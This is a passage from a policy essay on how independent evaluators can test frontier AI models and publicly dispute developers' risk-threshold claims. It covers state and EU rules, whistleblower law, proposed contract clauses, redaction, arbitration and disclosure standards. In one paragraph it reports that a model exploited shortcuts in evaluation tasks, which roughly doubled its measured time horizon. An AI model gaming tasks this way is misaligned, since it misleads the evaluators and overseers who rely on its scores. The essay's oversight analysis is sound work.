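Anthropic's position on such laws has been mixed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and lists SB 53 and SB 315 among the bills Anthropic backed. But the company also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei later opposed broad federal pre-emption of state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A federal law with weak audit terms could leave evaluators worse off if it replaced stronger state laws.

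### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed terms on outside evaluation than SB 53 does. Developers that sign the code can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a lot.

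The developer still appoints the evaluator. The developer must include any available outside reports in the documentation it sends to the European AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an NDA could limit what the regulator receives. The public sees only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

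The code's terms are more favorable to independent evaluators after a model is released. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable released models, including chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules. These commitments would remove several obstacles for an outsider who wants to dispute a threshold determination, although the developer still decides which applicants qualify.

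### Reporting to the authorities despite an NDA

SB 53 protects whistleblowers and forbids developers to use contracts to stop them from warning the authorities about a serious danger. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An early draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law does not. A METR researcher embedded at Anthropic is still METR's employee, so embedding alone probably wouldn't give that person protection.

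Federal trade secret law offers narrower protection. An individual, including a contractor, is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not expressly cover breach-of-contract lawsuits. It also requires a suspected violation, and a developer that misjudges a threshold in good faith may not have broken any law.

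EU law is broader. Its whistleblower directive covers self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act applies it to breaches of the act. A person is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. It is less clear how much this would help an American evaluator working for an American developer under a contract governed by American law.

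An evaluator can disclose evidence more safely when an authority formally demands it, because OpenAI's published exceptions clause permits disclosures that the law requires. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident and others, and the state could use that case to seek documents from the evaluators who investigated. The state would first need to know which evaluators to ask, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms can keep an unpublished evaluation secret.

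## Terms that would let an evaluator contradict a developer

Most outside evaluation still rests on contracts, so an evaluator's freedom to disagree depends mainly on what the developer will sign. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is below High for biological weapons, and an evaluator that has tested the model wants to reply in public that it is at High. To make that reply credible and useful, the evaluator needs:

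1. evidence about the same model and the same definition of the threshold;
2. enough time to gather the evidence and rule out mistakes;
3. the right to state its conclusion;
4. the right to publish enough evidence for others to take the conclusion seriously;
5. publication while the developer can still change its decision;
6. the right to reveal that the developer refused permission, removed something or ended the work early;
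7. protection afterwards for its income, its access and its legal position.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes versions of many of the clauses that would secure these things. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and AVERI, so it partly reflects what evaluators themselves would like, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

### The same model and the same threshold

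OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of OpenAI's published terms entitles an evaluator to a final checkpoint. A minimal clause would name the version that the developer intends to release and require the developer to supply it with and without refusals, along with the raw chain of thought. The developer would confirm in writing that its own determination concerns that version. If it then trained the model further, it would have to describe the change and reopen access for a few days. The developer would have less flexibility just before a launch, when engineers may still want to make improvements.

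After release, the evaluator can repeat some harmless tasks on the public model to partly check the developer's claim that it is the same version the evaluator tested. Similar scores wouldn't prove that the versions were identical, but a large gap would be worth asking about.

The evaluator also has to answer the same question as the developer. OpenAI distinguishes between tests of what a model can do, tests of how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A comparison can show that a new model is no better than the last one without showing whether either is below the High threshold. The contract should therefore record, before testing starts, how the developer interprets its threshold: how many systems count as "many", what tools and budget the model gets, and how confident the developer must be before it concludes that a model hasn't crossed it.

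Brundage and colleagues recommend a version of this called pre-registration, in which the evaluator fixes its questions, measures and criteria for success before it sees any results. Pre-registration would have helped with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, where whether a model meets the threshold may depend on whether the total speedup counts or only the part that comes from AI. The developer could no longer settle such questions after seeing the scores. The evaluator must still be free to call the developer's interpretation too lenient, since otherwise a developer could write a definition that no model would ever meet. It also needs to be free to investigate unexpected results that the registered plan didn't cover.

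It is harder to settle how deep the access should go. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in capability, and white-box access a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation. A disputed threshold determination seems to call for white-box access, but insisting on it today would probably end most negotiations. A more modest demand is access to any internal test result that the developer relies on for its determination, because an evaluator can hardly rebut evidence it hasn't seen.

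### Enough time, and an answer in time

Contracts could adopt the EU code's figure of 20 business days as a minimum, not counting time when access fails. The burden on the developer depends on how early it must finish the model. If the evaluator tests the final version for 20 business days, the developer takes five to comment on the draft, and five more are left for any change to the launch, the model has to be ready six weeks before release. If the evaluator spends the first 15 days on an earlier version and only the last five on the final one, the final version has to be ready three weeks before release.

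The five-day comment period would replace the developer's approval right. During that time, the developer could correct errors and point out secrets. If it didn't reply, the evaluator could publish. The developer would need staff ready to review the report on time, but OpenAI has already reviewed a METR report within five days.

A developer can reasonably want to avoid publication before launch, because it would reveal an unannounced product. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a fair minimum is that the evaluator delivers its conclusion privately before release and may publish it on release day, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model afterward. A developer can't recall a model that anyone can download, so before releasing one, any disagreement has to become public or at least reach someone with the power to stop the release.

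A right that takes effect on release day can't be used if the model is never released. Developers use some powerful models only internally, and OpenAI's Critical level applies during development. The clause therefore needs a fallback date, such as 60 days after the evaluator delivers its conclusion, when the right takes effect even if the model is still private.

### A conclusion that can't be confidential

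OpenAI's published definition of confidential information includes the evaluator's own findings. A contract could instead say that the evaluator's opinion on whether a model meets a threshold in a published safety framework, and its confidence in that opinion, are never confidential, whatever evidence they are based on. The wording about evidence is essential because OpenAI had the right to block METR's conclusions where they depended on non-public information. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let METR freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, comes close to this wording.

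The developer would lose control over news that could worry its customers, investors and regulators. No wording of the clause can prevent this, because the clause is meant to let such news out.

A bare conclusion is easy to dismiss, however. The evaluator also needs to publish evidence, and here the usual term lets a developer treat nearly everything it shared as secret. A narrower clause would list what the developer may remove:

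- logins, security arrangements and flaws that nobody has fixed yet;
- model architecture and training methods;
- details that would help someone carry out an attack;
- customer data and legally privileged material.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks that could help in drafting such a list: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, the bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that continues after it should have ended. None of these risks covers an accurate finding that embarrasses the company.

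A broad heading on the list, such as "training methods", could cover almost all the evidence about automated research, so the contract should also name facts that the developer can never remove, including the version tested, the dates, the budget, the number of attempts and the main scores with their uncertainty. OpenAI asks for much of this in its advice on evaluation reports, though it makes an exception for security and confidentiality.

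The uncertainty matters as much as the score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance published by Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the agreed threshold for a warning were 80%, the score would be above it, but the evaluator could not rule out that the model's true ability was below it. If the developer removed the interval, the warning would look more certain than it was. Readers would have nothing to assess if the developer removed the score.

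Finally, the evaluator should be free to say whether a redaction weakens its case. METR already has this right in its work with Anthropic, as does Apollo with OpenAI. SecureBio requires the same disclosure in its own reports.

### Refusals and early endings

METR let companies withdraw from the *Frontier Risk Report* without anyone finding out. A clause for threshold disputes should instead let the evaluator disclose, from the first day, that the engagement exists, which model or report it concerns and when it should finish. The clause should also let the evaluator disclose later that the developer had refused permission, cut off access or withheld something the evaluator had asked for. Anthropic allowed part of this when it let METR announce that a review of the company's February risk report was under way.

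Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditing rules in finance allow. An evaluator might write that it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold because the developer withheld the version of the model without refusals. This is fair only if the developer can publish its reasons beside the statement. Otherwise, a company that ended a test because someone stole an evaluator's login could look as if it were hiding a dangerous model.

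This is probably the least burdensome clause for a developer that behaves well. The developer may still dislike announcing that a model exists, but the notice could use a neutral label for the model until launch.

### Money, access and lawsuits afterwards

To enforce a ban on being terminated for its findings, an evaluator would have to prove the developer's motive. A short list of permitted grounds for termination, such as a security breach or a serious violation of the handling rules, would be easier to enforce. If the work ended early, the evaluator would keep its results and could publish them under the same terms. The developer would give up the ability to end the arrangement whenever it liked.

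The contract could also require the developer to pay the whole fee before testing starts, perhaps to a third party that releases it when the evaluator delivers a report, whatever its findings. This costs the developer little beyond earlier payment. It protects only the current fee, so the contract would also have to guarantee future work. In the earlier example, a critical report put $2 million of future work at risk and cost the evaluator an expected $600,000. Guaranteeing three-quarters of that work would reduce the expected cost to $150,000, but the developer would be committing in advance to pay an evaluator whose work it might come to consider poor.

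Paying evaluators from a common pool would end the developer's control over payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small and therefore at risk of depending on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. They note that accountancy rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, so the field can't meet that standard yet. A pool also needs someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat trial.

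An evaluator may also fear being sued over a critical report, especially one that lowers the company's share price. Developers can spend far more on lawyers than evaluators can, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems for this reason. The developer could promise not to sue over findings made in good faith, while keeping its right to sue over deliberate falsehoods or leaks of the listed secrets. Brundage and colleagues warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when a model causes harm.

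### A neutral arbiter

Deciding whether a passage reveals a training method often takes judgement, and at present the developer usually decides. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputed redactions and for other disagreements that the normal review can't resolve. They don't want arbitration to delay the audit significantly.

The developer and evaluator would choose the arbiter before testing begins, and the arbiter would already have permission to see confidential material. A decision on a redaction might take three business days. Meanwhile, the evaluator could publish everything that wasn't in dispute and mark where text was withheld. If publication had to wait for the decision, a developer could delay the report for weeks by disputing one sentence after another.

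The arbiter would decide only what counts as a secret, not whether the model is at High. This limits what the developer gives up, but the developer would still have to let another outsider see sensitive material and accept that it would sometimes lose. People with enough technical knowledge and no ties to either side may also be hard to find. No publicly described agreement is known to include an arbiter.

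### Which clauses matter most

Some of these clauses are of little use without others. Suppose a developer wrongly declares a model to be below a threshold, and an evaluator with access only to an early checkpoint has a 10% chance of finding convincing evidence of the mistake. If the developer would approve publication of that evidence 20% of the time, the public would learn of the mistake in only 2% of cases.

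Letting the evaluator publish freely raises the chance that it finds and publishes the evidence to only 10%, because it still rarely finds anything. If the developer instead supplies the final model but keeps its approval right, the chance of finding the evidence rises to 80%, but the chance of finding and publishing it is only 16%. With both changes, that chance is 80%. The percentages are invented, but because the chances of finding and publishing evidence multiply, a strong right to publish may achieve very little for an evaluator that saw the wrong model.

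| Clause | Where it exists | If this clause alone is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint, with and without refusals | METR had both for GPT-5.6 Sol; no published right to them | The developer can reply that the evaluator tested something else |
| Conclusion never confidential | Close to METR's terms at Anthropic | The developer can block the disagreement |
| Minimum window | Guidance in the EU code and the AEF-1 standard | The evaluator may find a warning sign but be unable to confirm it |
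| Notice right with a deadline | METR needs no approval at Anthropic; no published AI contract sets a fixed period | The developer can delay until the launch is over |
| Redaction by category, with core facts protected | Partly, for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI | Readers get an opinion without support |
| Threshold defined before testing | Proposed, as pre-registration | The dispute becomes an argument about words |
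| Right to disclose refusals and early endings | Partly, when METR announced a review of Anthropic | Outsiders may think no test took place |
| Listed grounds for termination | Only an idea | The evaluator may avoid annoying questions |
| Arbiter | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues | The developer can win disputes about secrets by insisting |
| Advance or pooled fees | Pooled fees in Gujarat; only proposed for AI | The evaluator may soften its report to protect its income |

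The final checkpoint and the protected conclusion come first, because an evaluator can hardly contradict a developer directly without both. The minimum window and the deadline for comments come next, because an evaluator with every other right can still run out of time. Protected evidence belongs with these four, because without it only people who already trust the evaluator have much reason to believe what it says.

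A written definition of the threshold matters less when a model is far over it, but could decide a close case. The remaining clauses mostly make an evaluator more likely to use its rights. Fees paid in advance probably rank last, since METR takes no fees and still worries about offending the companies. The right to disclose a refusal ranks higher than its modest effect on the evidence suggests, because it is easy to grant and gives outsiders some idea of what is still being withheld despite the other clauses.

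This order applies to an evaluator that tests one model. An embedded evaluator would care less about a fixed window and more about private conversations with staff and the grounds for termination.

### Leaks, mistakes and delay

Developers could object that all this would leak trade secrets. The redaction list covers what the evaluator publishes, but not what its staff remember and might, as Charnock and colleagues note, inadvertently carry to another developer. Developers can let evaluators read the most sensitive documents only on site, or show them to part of the team under a stricter NDA, but the staff who read them will still remember what they learned. For evidence about how to speed up AI research, the developer may be right to keep almost all the details out of public view, and the evaluator may have to settle for its conclusion, some protected scores and a full report to a regulator.

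A conclusion can help a competitor by showing that something is possible. But developers regularly publish high scores to attract customers, so it would be odd to treat the fact that a model is very good at finding software flaws as a trade secret only when it appears in a warning.

Evaluators can also be wrong. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the first calculation gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. When METR's reviewers examined the successful attempts, they found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks. Leaving those out reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator that published the first figure before this review would have more than doubled the model's apparent time horizon. Broken tasks can cause the opposite error by making a capable model fail.

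This is a good reason to let the developer comment, but a weak reason to let it decide. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections in the audit file and, where appropriate, in the report, so that readers can see how the auditor answered them. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind. The developer can also publish its own reply, usually to a much larger audience than the evaluator has.

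A second evaluator would help more. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, an evaluator that reported a crossing was right about 67% of the time. If a second evaluator with the same error rates also reports a crossing, the chance that they are right rises to 94%. That assumes the two make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they use the same tasks or harness. The developer would have to preserve the checkpoint for the second test, but a developer that believes the first evaluator is mistaken should want that test.

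Developers can fairly complain that a six-week timetable causes delay, but the complaint is less convincing for three weeks, given how long they sometimes use models internally before release. The full terms also needn't apply to every small update. A developer could reserve them for models that its own early tests place anywhere near a threshold. An evaluator would have to see those tests, because otherwise the developer could avoid scrutiny by declaring that the model was nowhere close.

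### Developers who refuse to take part

The most serious objection is that a developer may decline these terms, since evaluators need the leading developers more than those developers need any one evaluator.

Asking for the full terms may still be worthwhile. Under the invented percentages above, the full terms expose 80% of mistaken determinations and the weak terms expose 2%. If three-quarters of developers rejected the full terms, the public would still learn of 20% of the mistakes. But the developers most likely to reject them are probably those with the most to hide, so the real benefit would be smaller. Evaluators would also lose the chance to give those developers private warnings, which sometimes lead to fixes.

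Standard terms would strengthen evaluators' position. If each evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can hire the one that asks for the least demanding terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes SecureBio, has created AEF-1 as a common minimum. This works only if members turn down work that falls below the minimum, which is hard for a small organisation with one large client. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, yet it accepted an approval right for its review of Anthropic's risk report.

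Buyers have more power to make developers accept evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they purchase AI for uses such as health and defence, and that insurers could use audits to decide what they will cover. A developer that loses a government contract by refusing an evaluator has a financial reason to reconsider. Purchasing rules would have little effect on a company that sells nothing to governments or keeps its best model for itself, so the law may need to require such a company to accept evaluation. Wide participation also matters to the developers that agree, because otherwise they bear the cost and embarrassment of evaluation while a less careful rival avoids both.

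### Telling a regulator or the board

Letting the evaluator take its evidence to someone who is allowed to see everything would remove some of the conflict between secrecy and public warning. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, each of which may need a different level of detail. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

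A minimal clause would let the evaluator send its conclusion and all its evidence to the developer's board and to named authorities at any time, without asking permission. This would add little risk of leaks, since boards already handle secrets and regulators can promise to protect them. It would also let the evaluator raise concerns before launch without publishing them. A board that receives a written warning a week before release can stop the release, and its members would find it hard to claim later that they weren't told.

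But the board shares the company's interest in a successful launch and may trust its own staff over an outsider. A regulator is more independent but may lack the expertise to settle a technical argument or the power to act. If both do nothing, the public has no way of knowing that they were warned.

The EU comes closest to having a regulator that could check a disputed result itself. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules specify that this includes model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access a developer gives its own employees. An authority with those powers could repeat a disputed test without relying on either side's account. The rules on outside evaluators are less settled. The European Commission's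 *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, tentatively in July, on the independence and qualifications such evaluators should have.

The EU's code of practice requires developers to report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days when critical infrastructure is involved, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Disputes over a threshold need a similar deadline, because the warning is meant to allow action before an incident.

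Reporting to a board or regulator therefore works best when the evaluator also has the right to publish its conclusion. The evaluator could then tell the public that it disagrees with the developer and that an authority holds the full evidence. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they could ask the authority what it had done.

### What reports should disclose about their own terms

Until contracts improve, readers at least need to know which terms an evaluator worked under. For several years, hardly any reports disclosed those terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered several subjects. The scores measured disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks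 for openly describing a weakness.

Reports scored reasonably well on what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25, but averaged 0.35 on access and resources. The lowest average was 0.15, for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on integrity, including every report by METR, Apollo and UK AISI. Practice has improved since then, and METR's notes on independence are a clear example.

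An audit card is a standard summary that could stand alone or form part of a system card. Besides integrity and access, it covers who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, and how others reviewed the work. For each topic, the auditor should give reasons, assumptions and limitations. ISED sets a shorter minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

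Neither list has a main heading for the developer's power over the text. An evaluator could follow all five of ISED's points and never mention that the developer had a veto. AEF-1 does cover limits on publication, according to Brundage and colleagues. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, also discloses whether it received funding, which versions it tested, its access window, and whether limited access probably affected its judgement of the risk.

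Combining these sources gives a statement that would fit on the first page of an evaluation report:

- who chose the evaluator, who paid, and whether payment or future work depended on anything in the report;
- which version the evaluator tested, between which dates, and how it differed from the released one;
- what the evaluator asked for and did not get;
- which important facts came from the developer without verification;
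- whether the developer could approve, edit or redact the text, how long it had, and what changed as a result;
- whether the redactions affect the conclusion;
- what would make the conclusion out of date, such as further training or a new set of tools.

The statement should appear even when the answers are reassuring. If evaluators disclosed a veto only when a developer had used it, readers who saw no mention of one could not tell whether the developer had vetoed nothing or the evaluator had forgotten to disclose it.

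Most of these answers reveal nothing a competitor could use. Brundage and colleagues accept that the detailed scope of an audit may have to stay private, but they argue that readers need to know who carried it out, when, why and how. An evaluator bound by OpenAI's published definition of confidential information would still need permission to publish much of this page. A clause allowing the evaluator to describe its own contract terms, perhaps without the exact fee, would remove the need for that permission.
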